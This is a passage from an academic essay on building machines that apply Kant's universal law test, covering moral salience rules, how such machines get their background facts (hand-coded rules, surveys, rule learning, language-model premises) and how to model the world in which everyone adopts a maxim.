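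The American philosopher Barbara Herman gives this role to *rules of moral salience*. According to Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, these have the form "x is morally salient", where x is an ordinary feature of a situation, such as a lie or a promise. In Tsu's description of Herman's model, the agent perceives the situation through these rules, uses the features they pick out to formulate a maxim, tests the maxim, and makes a moral judgment on the result.

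Vaccarino Bremner quotes Herman as saying that the rules are "not themselves moral rules". Sanwoolu (2025) contrasts them with prima facie duties, the British philosopher W. D. Ross's term for duties that can outweigh one another. A prima facie duty not to lie counts against lying, while a salience rule only marks the lie as needing moral attention. People acquire the rules through upbringing and moral training, so the rules vary with culture and education. A Metapsychology review of Herman's later book *Moral Literacy* describes the result as a "second nature", made up of concepts, emotions and motives as well as rules.

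The universal law test cannot supply these rules, because it applies only to maxims that somebody has already formulated. A rule that marks false statements as salient applies to the lying promise, to a joke, and to the lie that sends a murderer away from his victim, so the test is still needed to determine which of these is wrong.

Herman also wants the rules to rest on morality, not just on custom. She traces them to what Kant calls a fact of reason, our awareness of the moral law and so of ourselves as moral agents. Vaccarino Bremner objects that Kant goes straight on to the formula of universal law in the relevant passage, so the "moral law" there may simply be that formula and give the rules no separate foundation. Tsu reads Herman as grounding the rules in the formula of humanity, so that a feature is salient if it bears on treating people as ends. On that reading too, a machine that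 runs only the universal law test would have to get the rules from elsewhere.

Tsu doubts that rules can identify the morally relevant features of a situation, because almost any feature can matter in some context and no one can have a rule for each. The color of a man's shoelaces, for example, is normally irrelevant, but it matters if he has promised his girlfriend to wear yellow ones on their date. The rules also have exceptions. Causing pain is not especially salient when a nurse draws blood, and neither is lying in a game of bluff. Herman accepts that the rules leave out exceptions, because they have to be simple enough to guide people. Tsu concludes that the rules merely summarize what people already perceive without them.

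For a machine, this makes salience rules defeasible, like the facts about lenders. A missed feature is the more serious error, because it never reaches the test. But false alarms matter too. Each irrelevant detail in a maxim makes it narrower and therefore easier to universalize, so a machine that includes too many could accidentally tailor its maxims to pass the test.

Herman later gave the test a smaller role. The Berkley Center's *Barbara Herman’s Visit to the Moral Innovation Seminar* reports that she suggested setting aside the reading of Kant on which moral content comes from testing maxims. It also reports Hegel's charge that this reading is empty without some prior indication of what counts as a moral question.

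### Whether the background can be purely factual

Olson claims that his logic can evaluate actions without built-in moral intuition, given enough "non-normative" background knowledge. But he concedes that choosing the right description probably still requires moral judgment. His logic may therefore reduce the need for human intuition without removing it.

Hooker and Kim go further and say that their method calls on human judgment "only in matters of fact". They are arguing against Michael and Susan Anderson, whose system learns a decision principle from cases that ethicists have already judged. In one case, a patient refuses a medication that would make him slightly more comfortable, and the machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The Andersons assume that notifying the supervisor would violate the patient's autonomy and that the right answer is not to notify. Hooker and Kim reply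 that autonomy protects action plans, and that not wanting the supervisor to know is a preference, not an action plan. Notifying the supervisor would therefore violate the patient's autonomy only if it led to some restriction on what he plans to do.

Hooker and Kim's reply removes the appeal to expert opinion, but they and the Andersons disagree about what autonomy protects, not about any fact in the case. Hooker and Kim settle that question with a definition. They argue for the definition, so it is not arbitrary, but someone who thinks patients have a claim to confidentiality will see it as a moral position.

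The lying promise raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The machine's background knowledge must include what counts as a promise, when a promise is false, and that the deceit is worth mentioning.

Whether someone has made a promise is an *institutional* fact, which holds only because people share certain rules, just as paper is money only because people treat it as money. Someone who says "I'll pay you back" to a friend makes a promise, while an actor who says it on stage does not. A programmer can describe this much of the practice without approving of it.

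The classification is open to dispute in borderline cases. Sanwoolu discusses a person who has promised Toby $5,000 under duress. Either this was never a valid promise, so the maxim of keeping promises does not apply, or it was a promise and the person needs a new maxim about promises made under duress. Sanwoolu leaves the question to practical judgment, the capacity to apply a general rule to a particular case. Deciding what counts as duress can itself take moral judgment. If a shopkeeper threatens to call the police unless a thief promises to return the goods, most people would say the promise binds, because they consider the threat legitimate. Karli's case does not raise this difficulty, since nobody forced her.

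Deciding whether a promise is false may take moral judgment. Karli, who does not intend to repay, clearly makes a false promise. A borrower who hopes to repay but knows she probably can't is harder to classify, and a designer who has to draw the line will probably ask how candid she must be with the lender. Olson's third background fact could also cause confusion, because his wording describes people who *break* their promises to repay, while his formula describes people who make false ones. Someone who borrows honestly and then can't repay because she loses her job breaks a promise without having made a false one.

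The most contestable item is the judgment that the deceit is worth mentioning. The machine does not receive this judgment as a separate fact, because whoever writes "false promise" has already made it. Karli could truthfully describe her action as asking Jan for money, and everyone who needs money could ask for it. On Herman's view, it takes moral training to see that this description leaves out something important.

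A defender of purely factual inputs could answer that, on the practical reading, the maxim should mention whatever the action's success depends on, because the test is whether the action still achieves its purpose. Karli gets the money only because Jan believes a promise that Karli does not mean to keep. She gets the job only because the cells she destroys are Jan's. The first man at the pump kills the Nazis only because the water is poisoned. All of these are causal facts that someone with no moral education could find.

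This seems right, so the standard example needs less moral knowledge than Herman's model suggests. But the causal criterion picks out only features that help the agent succeed. The poison contributes nothing to the second man's wages, so the criterion leaves it out, just as his intention did. A harmful side effect gets into a maxim only if somebody already thinks it matters. Even then, there might be no contradiction on the practical reading, since he would still earn his wages if everyone acted as he does, and the machine would have to test for a contradiction in the will.

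O'Neill later tried to keep moral salience out of practical judgment altogether. According to Vaccarino Bremner, O'Neill argued that noticing a case of bullying is a theoretical matter that comes before deciding what to do about it. This suggests that one component of a machine could report the facts and another could run the test. Vaccarino Bremner replies that seeing an episode as bullying rather than teasing already means seeing that one should intervene. If so, a component that labels an episode "bullying" has done part of the moral work.

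### Whether the test is circular

According to the circularity objection, if people need moral knowledge to write a maxim, the test only returns what they put in. This is true of some inputs. A machine given the rule "deceit is wrong" will reject the lying promise whatever information it has about lenders, so universalizing the maxim makes no difference. But if the input is only that deceit is worth mentioning, the verdict is still open. Singh's program, for example, reaches different verdicts on lying and joking, though both involve saying something false. Her definitions of the two acts contain no moral verdicts, since they refer only to what the speaker knows and what the goal requires others to believe. Moral judgment may have led her to distinguish lying from joking, but it did not determine the program's verdicts.

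A judge depends on legal training in much the same way. When a man says that he signed a contract at gunpoint, she knows from her training that the gun matters and the color of the pen does not. She still has to apply the law on duress, and the result may surprise her. The law helps decide the case even though a person without training could not apply it.

A judge learns which features of a case matter from the same statutes and precedents that she later applies, so she can check her training against them. A person applying the formula of universal law cannot check his moral training this way, because the formula does not mention particular features of actions, such as poison or deceit. If his upbringing has taught him not to notice the suffering of slaves, he will write maxims that do not mention it, and many of these will pass. The test cannot identify the omission, although it can show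 that a feature he did notice is harmless in a given case.

A machine could try to avoid this dependence by testing many descriptions of the same act. Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's chatbot, for the maxim of a man named Harry who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini first gave the maxim of using the oven even though it wastes energy, and classified it as impossible to universalize. When Sanwoolu asked for other possible maxims, Gemini gave three. Using whatever appliances are available would probably fail, using the oven because he could not afford a better one might pass or fail, and using it once while working toward a more sustainable solution would probably pass.

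Sanwoolu takes the answers as evidence that such models can simulate sensitivity to context, but notes that Gemini reasoned from consequences rather than duty. The exchange is a single conversation with a system not trained for the task. It also reproduces Anscombe's problem, because the verdict ranged from failing to passing and the answers did not settle which maxim was Harry's.

A simple rule for combining the verdicts on an act's different descriptions would not help either. If the machine forbids an act whenever at least one true description fails the test, it will forbid a driver from taking the back road to avoid traffic, since the back road would fill up if everyone took it. If it permits an act whenever at least one true description passes, it will permit murder, because the murderer is also moving his arm, and that description passes.

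## Where a machine's background facts come from

After someone decides how to describe Karli's act, the machine still needs facts about how lenders behave. A designer can write these facts down, collect data, have a program learn rules from cases, or ask a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Gemini.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How errors get in | What corrects them |
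|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing facts by hand | The programmer's own knowledge | A few strict statements | The programmer picks facts that give the expected verdict | Somebody spots a bad verdict and rewrites a fact |
| Collecting data | A question that an ethical principle poses about the world, and observations | An answer to the question | People mispredict what they would do in a world they have never seen | Better or newer observations |
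| Learning from cases | Descriptions of cases, each with a label | General rules | Wrong labels, or no term for a feature that matters | Further cases |
| Asking a language model | A problem in ordinary language | Premises, or a whole program | Plausible falsehoods and bad translations into logic | A logic solver, for malformed programs but not for false premises |

### Facts written by hand

Olson's three proofs use seven background facts: three for the lying promise, two for murder and two for refusing help. Singh's proof against lying needs only one, the convention of trust. These are few enough for a reader to check every one. But Olson and Singh knew which verdicts they wanted, since Kant had condemned the lying promise and nearly everyone condemns murder. A programmer who gets the expected verdict has little reason to look for mistakes. Olson's B3, on which one false promise destroys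 all trust, is a mistake of this kind. To catch it, the programmer has to test the facts on cases that weren't used to choose them, such as honest borrowing. Singh's joke is another test case, since it relies on the same convention of trust as the lie.

Facts written for one maxim seldom help with the next. Olson's B1 concerns people who want travel money, and his facts about murder concern rivals for a job, so a maxim of jumping the queue at a bakery would need new facts. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, make a similar complaint about an earlier group of moral programs. They write that the programmer has to write a different program for each case and states how an action is connected to its consequences, which the program ought to infer.

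A large store of common sense might save some of this work. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, employs people to enter everyday knowledge in a logical language. Most of its rules are defaults, and its editors sort them into contexts that may contradict one another. This would suit a Kantian machine, which needs one account of lenders for the actual world and another for the universalized world. ConceptNet, which grew out of a project in which volunteers typed in everyday facts, is simpler and links words and short phrases with labels such as "is used for" and "causes". A link could connect promising with trust, but it has no place for a condition, so it could not express that lenders stop believing promises when most borrowers lie. Olson and Singh use neither collection. A large collection wouldn't help them much, because the fact they most need is how trust falls as lying spreads, and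 an editor can enter that only after somebody has worked it out.

### Data that settle a question posed by the principle

Another way to find out how lenders behave is to ask them. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a hybrid in which ethical theory determines which questions about the world need answering, and observation or machine learning supplies the answers. They do not want a machine to learn ethics from data, because it would also learn people's prejudices. They cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began to produce racist messages after people on Twitter sent it some. Even without prejudice, they argue, the fact that people behave a certain way does not show that they ought to.

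In the hybrid, an ethical principle therefore yields a *test proposition*, a statement that has to be true if the action is to be ethical. Their version of the universal law test, the generalization principle, gives this one for an agent a:

◇ₐ P(∀x (C(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C and A are the reasons and action of an agent a, as in Hooker and Kim's action plans. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ₐ means "a can rationally believe that". In words, a must be able to rationally believe that everyone could act on a's reasons while a still had those reasons and acted on them.

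Suppose a man steals a watch on open display in a shop for two reasons: he wants an item on display, and he can get away with stealing it. The theft is ethical only if he can rationally believe it possible that everyone with these two reasons steals, that he still has both reasons, and that he steals. Kim and colleagues hold that he cannot. If everyone stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it, so he would lose one of his reasons. How shops would react is a question of fact, and Kim and colleagues suggest collecting answers from shop owners about what they would do if theft were widespread.

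Taken literally, the test proposition is too weak for a survey to refute. Even if 95 out of 100 owners say they would install cameras, it remains physically possible that they would all neglect to, allowing the thief to get away with it. Kim and colleagues read "possible" this generously in another example, where a pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another car close behind it. They find no fault with braking, because the driver can rationally believe that a crash is avoidable "even if this is improbable". By the same standard, a thief can rationally believe that shops might stay unguarded, so the theft passes the test.

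A designer could fix this by replacing "possible" with "likely" and choosing a threshold. The survey could also support a default rule that shops protect themselves against widespread theft unless there is information to the contrary. A farm stall with an honesty box might be an exception, since the farmer can't afford a guard for a few boxes of eggs. Either way, the survey supports only claims about what usually happens, and the logic must be able to use such claims. The owners' answers are also predictions about a world that none of them has lived in.

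McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, points out that the hybrid does not allow for principles that hold generally but have exceptions, which he, following Powers, thinks a Kantian ethics may need. He also doubts that a machine could evaluate a test proposition at all. It would have to judge what it is rational to believe and what people take to justify their actions. It would also have to imagine a world in which everyone steals, a task McDonald thinks goes far beyond the pattern recognition that neural networks do well. In a footnote he adds that such networks are "brittle", meaning they can fail badly on certain inputs, so even the ordinary facts they report may be wrong. He also thinks the hybrid separates facts from values too sharply.

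Kim and colleagues partly answer the worry about rational belief. In their discussion of self-driving vehicles, the agent a is the software's designer, and the test propositions need not appear in the finished system. The designer could settle them in advance, using surveys and statistics, and load only the approved plans. However, such a vehicle would not test maxims itself, and it would have no facts to reason from in a situation the designer had not considered. McDonald's objection therefore still applies to any machine that has to test new maxims on its own.

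### Rules learned from cases

A machine can also work out general rules from particular cases. In *inductive logic programming*, a learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ and negative examples E⁻, and searches for a set of rules H such that

B ∪ H ⊨ E⁺ and B ∪ H ⊭ E⁻

The rules and the background facts together must entail the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The designer lists the terms that may appear in a rule, which keeps the search manageable.

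In *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019) use this method to teach a customer service chatbot which answers are unethical. A trainer describes each answer and judges it. The learner produces rules for a program written in answer set programming, a form of logic programming that includes negation as failure.

In the first case, the chatbot tells a customer that a product is a healthy way to lose weight. The trainer records that no evidence supports the claim and labels the answer unethical. From this single case, the learner forms a rule that is far too general:

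unethical(V) ← answer(V)

This rule makes every answer unethical. The next answer is supported by evidence, and the trainer labels it not unethical. The learner then adds a condition, so that an answer is unethical if no evidence supports it. Later the trainer condemns the claim that customers will get fat without the product, which exploits their emotions and spreads a false belief. The trainer accepts another answer that exploits emotions but spreads no false belief. The learner then adds a second rule, under which an answer is unethical if it spreads a false belief.

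The learner narrows a general rule by adding conditions instead of writing exceptions. A rule with an exception, such as "an answer is unethical unless evidence supports it", would give the same result as the narrowed rule in each weight-loss case. The results would differ if nobody had recorded whether there is any evidence. The narrowed rule wouldn't apply, because the trainer has to enter "no evidence supports it" as a fact. With the exception rule and negation as failure, the program would call the answer unethical because it could not derive that evidence supports it.

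These rules are moral verdicts, because their conclusion is that an answer is unethical. They come from the trainer's judgments, some of which are debatable. In Dyoub and colleagues' other set of cases, an employee truthfully tells a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials. The trainer labels this unethical because it is unprofessional to speak badly of competitors, though a customer might well prefer to know, and the program learns a rule to that effect. In a later review, *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) want ethicists to determine such rules or at least approve them, and they describe ethical rules as default rules. A Kantian machine that took its rules from this learner would therefore be accepting defeasible duties, and it would have no need to universalize anything.

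But the method does not require moral labels. A trainer could describe a hundred loans and record whether the lender believed the borrower. From these, a learner that can handle negation as failure might infer the defeasible rule that a lender believes a promise to repay unless the borrower is a known liar. A program could then apply this rule to a universalized world in which every borrower in need is a known liar. The data could not confirm that the rule holds there, since all the loans come from a world in which most borrowers are honest. And if the designer's list of terms did not include collateral, the learner could never discover why a pawnbroker lends to people he doesn't believe.

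*Question Answering with LLMs and Learning from Answer Sets* (2025) is closer to this use of the method. A language model processes the text of short stories, and a learning system infers commonsense rules for answering questions about them. The labels are therefore correct answers to ordinary questions.

A system can learn a rule from few examples. Dyoub and colleagues' system took under two seconds to learn one from three positive and two negative examples. The rule covers an employee who calls a product environmentally friendly when this is irrelevant to the customer's question. But Dyoub and colleagues warn that XHAIL, the learner they used for this rule, becomes much slower as the number of examples grows.

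### Premises from language models

According to *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025), common sense is easier to learn from data than to formalize in logic, and language models do much better on reasoning benchmarks than logical formalizations do. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the ability to apply a stated default (birds fly, so Tweety flies) from the ability to use unstated knowledge (John put his hand in a fire, so it is hurt). If a symbolic program handles the exceptions, a designer needs only the second ability from a language model.

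Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues (2026), in *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic*, built a system called ARGOS on this division of labor. It starts with a problem in logical form and a statement to prove or disprove. If a logic solver can do neither, the system takes some facts the solver has established and has a language model complete a rule of the form "if these hold, then …". The model then scores the rule for common sense and for relevance. If both scores are high enough, the system adds the rule and runs the solver again. ARGOS also has the model answer the question directly five times, and stops early if enough of the answers agree.

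In one example, the statement to be checked is that the arctic fox's coat turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. The solver cannot decide from the passage whether this is true. The model first adds the rule that a fox that turns white reflects the sun, then the rule that whatever reflects the sun does not absorb it. After one more step, the solver can show that the statement is false.

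Cotnareanu and colleagues tested ARGOS on true-or-false questions, so guessing gets about half right. They used a small model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) on a version of the reasoning benchmark FOLIO with some links missing. A solver without extra premises scored 43%, a majority vote of twenty answers from the model scored 71%, and ARGOS scored 81%. On puzzles about family relations, the scores were 50%, 69% and 76%. With a larger model, ARGOS corrected 112 of the majority vote's wrong answers to the family puzzles and changed 35 of its right answers to wrong ones. On three easier benchmarks, ARGOS did about as well as the vote. Translation into logic was a larger source of error on QUAIL, a set of reading comprehension questions, where accuracy fell from 82% to 73% when the researchers stopped filtering out bad translations.

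The premises missing from these tests are easy to supply. Annotators created gaps in FOLIO by replacing words with near-synonyms, so the system has to supply, for example, the fact that a professor is a teacher. A fact about how lenders react when everyone lies is much harder to supply.

ARGOS would also have trouble with the universalized world for two reasons. First, it counts a rule as common sense if the rule seems true to the model *without any context*. "If someone promises to repay, the lender believes it" surely does, but it is false in a world where everybody in need lies. Second, ARGOS's rules are strict, so the solver cannot withdraw this one. The researchers assume that common sense never contradicts the premises of the problem, but here it would. A Kantian program would then report a contradiction in the maxim when the actual clash was between two of the program's facts. A defeasible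 logic would need to state the same rule as a default.

The same group later dropped the assumption that common sense is the same for everyone. Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), in *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, give the example of a birthday invitation that doesn't mention gifts. Sensible people disagree about whether to bring one. Their system, PACS, has a language model generate many alternative sets of premises, L₁ to L_K, each of which is enough for a solver to settle the question. It then estimates the probability that a statement c is true, given the stated premises S, as the proportion of sets from which c follows:

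AP(S, c) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ 1[S ∧ Lₖ ⊢ c]

If this is more than half, the system answers "true". With the small model, PACS scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL, compared with 78% and 73% for ARGOS. The ARGOS scores are the same as those it got with the bad translations left in. On CosmosQA, another reading comprehension benchmark, the two systems tied at 82%. The researchers attribute this partly to frequent mistakes in translating the model's sentences into logic.

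This method could be useful for the lying promise. Some premise sets would include the claim that lenders refuse anyone they think is lying, and others the claim that people lend to a brother regardless. The program could run the universal law test with each set and show how often the maxim fails, which is more informative than one verdict from one set of facts. But the vote must be on a factual question, such as whether lenders would still lend. A vote on whether lying is wrong would only count opinions, and these would all come from a single model rather than from people, so a mistake that the model makes consistently would win every vote.

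People who code background facts by hand know which verdict they want, which can bias their choice of facts. A language model can be biased in the same way if the designer reveals the conclusion. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes a system for arguments with unstated premises. Its prompt gives the model a premise and a claim, and asks for a short chain of statements leading to the claim and a second chain leading to a neutral or contradictory conclusion. That is sensible for reconstructing somebody's argument, but a designer who asked a model why universal lying makes promises useless would get reasons whether or not it does. It would be safer to ask how lenders treat borrowers before mentioning the maxim.

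Language models can also write whole programs with default rules. According to *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), earlier systems needed carefully designed prompts, hand-written knowledge modules or human help. The paper replaces these with a loop in which the model corrects its own program. In *Distilling Answer Set Programming Theories from Large Language Models* (2026), Higuera Ruiz, Hofmarcher and Leoveanu-Condrei gave nine models an empty file, a solver and up to an hour to write the rules for answering questions about pictures and videos. A program could then answer a question such as "Is the frisbee yellow?" from a list of the objects in the picture.

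On a benchmark of real photographs, 57 hand-written rules answered 77.5% of the questions correctly. Three of the four strongest models wrote rules that scored between 92.8% and 98.8%. The fourth, GPT-5, scored 41.8% because its programs often produced no answer. The weakest models mostly failed to produce working programs. Nearly all of the best models' errors were wrong answers from well-formed programs, which a solver cannot detect.

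This is impressive, but the models could check their rules against training questions with known answers, and those rules described how to process a question, not how people behave. The designer of a Kantian machine has no known answers about universalized worlds. The designer could give the model a list of maxims with the accepted verdicts, and the model would probably find facts that reproduce them. B3 would be one such fact, unless the list also included honest borrowing.

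### When promises become enforceable

Suppose Karli's society replaces handshakes with written contracts that courts enforce. Jan no longer has to believe that Karli means to repay, because she can sue if Karli doesn't. Like the pawnbroker, Jan might keep lending even if every borrower lied, at least to people with wages or property that a court could seize. The lying promise would then still get the money, so Olson's fact B2, that a promise gets money only if the lender believes it, would be false.

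A hand-coded program cannot detect a change in how people lend. Olson's proof depends only on the facts he wrote down, so it stays valid even if lending changes, and the machine will then go on forbidding the lie for a reason that no longer applies. A knowledge base such as Cyc has the same weakness, although it has more editors who might notice the change.

Kim and colleagues describe how drivers in some parts of the world may enter a main road without waiting for a gap, because other drivers expect it and make allowances, while the same move is dangerous elsewhere. They would find out which custom applies by surveying local opinion, and repeating the survey years later would show whether the custom had changed. A statistical model trained on undated loan records from before and after contracts were introduced would instead mix the two periods.

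A rule learner can detect when a new case contradicts its rules, such as when a lender distrusts the borrower and lends anyway. XHAIL then has to learn again from all the old and new cases together, so Dyoub and colleagues prefer a learner that revises its existing rules, partly so that it can keep up as ethics changes. The old cases are still accurate records of how lenders behaved. The learner can fit the old and new cases into one set of rules only if its list of terms includes contracts, which the designer may not have thought of when all loans were agreed by handshake.

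A language model is trained on text about both handshakes and contracts, so it can probably supply facts about either if the question specifies the period. It will lack facts about changes after its training unless someone gives it newer documents. If the question doesn't specify a period, a majority vote like the one in PACS will favor whichever practice is the model's default.

If B2 is a default rule, the designer can at first treat loans under contract as exceptions. But once most loans are under contract, the rule no longer describes what usually happens, and somebody has to replace it.

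## Building the world in which everyone adopts the maxim

A machine's facts describe the actual world, whatever their source. But to test Karli's maxim, the machine has to construct the world in which every borrower in her position lies, and the verdict depends on how it constructs that world.

### Rawls's adjusted social world

The American philosopher John Rawls, in *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000), divides the test into four steps.

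1. The agent states a maxim: to do X in circumstances C for the sake of Y, unless Z.
2. The agent generalizes it into a precept, that everyone is to do X in those circumstances for that purpose.
3. The agent turns the precept into a law of nature, under which everyone always does X in those circumstances, as if by instinct.
4. The agent adds this law to the existing laws of nature, as people understand them, and works out what the world would be like once the new law has had its full effect.

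Rawls calls the result an *adjusted social world*. Karli may act on her maxim only if she can intend to act on it as a member of that world and can also will that world. The lying promise fails the first condition, because a rational person cannot plan to do what she knows she cannot do.

In this world, everyone in need *tries* to make a lying promise. Rawls does not say outright that everyone makes one, because other laws may prevent it. If the law were that everyone in need succeeds in making such promises, it would contradict the conclusion that nobody can, and a machine would have no consistent world in which to place Karli. "Everyone" means everyone in the circumstances the maxim specifies, so the size of the change depends on how many people are in them. None of these people stays honest out of habit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* describes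 unanimous acceptance and strict compliance as familiar assumptions in moral philosophy.

Rawls also assumes that the new law is public, which he calls the publicity condition. People learn from experience and remember the past, so everyone comes to know that borrowers in need lie, and knows that everyone else knows it. Rawls grants that many real laws of nature are not public knowledge, but thinks it appropriate to assume that laws arising from people's maxims are. Kleingeld and Singh rely on similar assumptions.

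His perpetuity condition requires Karli to imagine that the adjusted world has always existed. If she could will that the law begin tomorrow, she might make a fortune by deceit before lenders caught on.

The existing laws of nature carry over into the adjusted world, including psychological laws, such as that people remember the past. Most particular facts about the past cannot carry over. If borrowers in need have always lied, for example, no lender remembers a time when they repaid. Courts and pawnshops are harder to classify, since they are neither laws of nature nor mere accidents, and the four steps do not settle whether they carry over.

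For the contradiction in the will, Rawls withholds some facts. The British philosopher Henry Sidgwick had imagined a strong man who expects to gain more than he loses if nobody helps anybody, and who could therefore will such a world. Rawls suggests that a person applying the test should ignore everybody's particular aims, including his own, and reason as if he did not know his place in the adjusted world. A programmer who follows Rawls would have to remove facts such as "Karli is rich and never ill" before the machine runs this part of the test.

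Rawls also changes the test so that the agent compares a world of mutual aid with a world of indifference and chooses the one that secures what Kant calls "true human needs", such as food, rest and education. Any rule of mutual aid will sometimes require people to help when they badly want not to, so a test that rejected every maxim that conflicts with a person's will would reject helping along with indifference. A program for Rawls's version would need a list of true human needs and a way to compare worlds, while Olson's program only checks for a contradiction within a single world.

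### Sesardić's doubts about the collapse of trust

Rawls assumes that the adjusted world settles into an equilibrium that people can figure out. Neven Sesardić (2020), in *Kant Can't Get No . . . Contradiction*, argues that Kant and his defenders get this equilibrium wrong, and that universal adoption of the maxim need not end promising.

People who lie only when it serves their interest will often keep their promises. A borrower with a good job and a reputation to protect may be worth lending to even if he would cheat given the chance, so lenders would check borrowers more carefully but still lend to some. If 20% of promises were deceitful and nobody could tell which, a lender could still assign a probability of 0.8 to any given promise being honest.

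Sesardić also objects that public knowledge is available to everyone, but not everyone has it. There is probably no law of nature that every living person knows. Children would still grow up trusting others, and some adults will believe almost anything, as the profits of email fraud show. A liar would therefore still get the money by finding one such person.

Rawls can answer this objection because he stipulates the publicity condition as part of the imagined world and does not predict that it would hold. Sesardić complains that Rawls gives no reason for the condition, but Rawls connects it to the idea that acceptable precepts belong to the public legislation of a moral community. Someone whose plan depends on a few people not having heard of the law is not treating it as public legislation.

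Sesardić's point about enforcement is harder to answer. Like the pawnbroker, a lender who can sue or threaten a borrower doesn't need to trust him. The perpetuity condition stops Karli from profiting while lenders adjust, but it also works against Rawls by giving lenders unlimited time to invent courts, collateral and credit checks. Her lie might then still get her the travel money, but she could not keep it if the courts work. So the lying promise still fails if her purpose is to have the money *and never repay it*, though the contradiction then doesn't depend on trust.

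### Adding the law to the facts

Olson's construction, the simplest, leaves the machine's facts as they are and adds the universal law as one more strict premise. If the programmer also includes the fact that Jan believes promises to repay, the universal law becomes false, because under B3 a single lie ends all belief. Karli's maxim then fails for the same bad reason as her walk in the park. The programmer must therefore leave out "promises are usually believed" and write down the conditions under which belief ends. By then the programmer has already imagined the new world, and the machine only draws the conclusion. The construction also leaves out time, which happens to suit the perpetuity condition.

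### The nearest possible world

A machine could instead look for the world that differs least from ours among those in which the law holds. Robert Stalnaker in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973 used this idea to explain conditionals about what would have happened. Roughly, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when C is true in the possible worlds most similar to the actual one in which A is true. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single nearest world, while Lewis allowed for ties. (According to Olson, Kroy's formalization of 1976 also used possible worlds, but these followed Jaakko Hintikka's semantics, which does not rank worlds by similarity.)

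Conditionals of this kind are defeasible. It can be true that lenders would still believe promises if one borrower lied, but false that they would if every borrower lied. "Promises are usually believed" therefore works much like a default rule, staying true in the imagined world unless the supposition undermines it.

The nearest world in which the supposition holds may be one in which it has no wider effects. The philosopher Kit Fine raised this problem for Lewis with the example of President Nixon and the nuclear button. If Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world in which he presses it and a wire fails is much more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. In the same way, a world in which every needy borrower lies and lenders fail to notice is more like ours than a world without credit. In that world Karli's lie works, so the machine finds no contradiction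 and permits the lie.

An even smaller change could make the law true without any lying. If only a few people need money, a world in which each of them happens to find some is very similar to ours. The law that everyone who needs money lies is vacuously true there, because nobody needs any. The designer could exclude this world by holding fixed Olson's fact that somebody else wants travel money, but nearness alone does not determine which facts to hold fixed.

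Lewis replied to Fine in 1979 by changing what counts as similar. The nearest world matches ours exactly until shortly before the button is pressed, departs from the laws of nature by one small miracle, and then follows the laws. A world in which the wire fails would require another miracle, so it is further away. This gives the right answer about Nixon. For promises, it gives a world in which everyone in need starts lying on a particular day to lenders who have trusted borrowers all their lives. The first liars get their money, and Karli could be one of them. Rawls's perpetuity condition excludes exactly this interval. To meet that condition, the imagined world would have to differ from ours throughout its history, so matching our past could no longer guide the machine. It would instead have to rely on laws about how lenders respond to liars, which the designer would have to supply.

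### Intervening on a causal model

The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Joseph Halpern developed models that keep such laws explicit. In a *causal model*, an equation determines the value of each variable from its causes. Bentzen and Lindner use such models for the formula of humanity. In one of their examples, the light is on if someone presses the switch and the bulb is not broken, and a person can read if the light is on. An *intervention* sets a variable directly, overriding its equation but leaving the others unchanged. If we set "the bulb is broken" to true, the light goes off and the person can no longer read, but the switch stays pressed.

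Three rough equations would do for lending:

- A borrower lies if he or she is in need and dishonest.
- Lenders believe promises if few borrowers lie.
- A borrower gets a loan if he or she promises to repay and lenders believe promises.

To impose Karli's maxim, the designer replaces the first equation with "a borrower lies if he or she is in need". This goes slightly beyond Bentzen and Lindner, whose interventions only set variables to true or false. The other equations still apply, so if many people are in need, lenders stop believing promises and Karli gets no loan. "Promises are usually believed" is now a variable whose value the machine recalculates, rather than a premise it must keep or delete.

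A further intervention could test whether Karli's action still serves her purpose. Bentzen and Lindner call y a *but-for cause* of an outcome if both are true and the outcome becomes false when an intervention makes y false. In the actual world, Karli's promise is a but-for cause of her getting the money. Once everyone in need lies, she gets no money, so her promise is no longer a but-for cause of getting it. This test would give FULL a more exact account of causation, and Olson plans to explore such models. Bentzen and Lindner did not need universalization because they were modeling the formula of humanity. Their model of a false promise contains only the act of borrowing and the consequence that Bob keeps $100 forever, with no other borrowers and no variable for belief.

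Feedback complicates the construction. Bentzen and Lindner, following Halpern, exclude models in which two variables depend on each other, because the equations may then fail to determine their values. But trust depends on how many people lie, and it also affects how many manage to. A designer can remove this mutual dependence by dating the variables, so that trust in March depends on lies in February. The machine then needs rules about what persists from one month to the next, and the designer has to choose the month in which to judge Karli's maxim.

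The equations themselves may also change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticized economic forecasting on the grounds that a relationship that held under one policy may fail under another, because people adapt to the new policy. Similarly, an equation fitted to lenders who meet few liars is weak evidence of how lenders would behave if they met only liars. They might begin to ask for collateral, and the third equation would then be false.

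### Simulating borrowers and lenders

A simulation can handle feedback without difficulty. Suppose a program contains a thousand borrowers and a hundred lenders. Every borrower in need lies, each lender remembers who has repaid her and decides whom to believe, and the program runs month after month until lending settles down. "Promises are usually believed" becomes a statistic, the share of promises that lenders accept, which the program can measure at any point. To respect the perpetuity condition, the designer can look only at the settled state.

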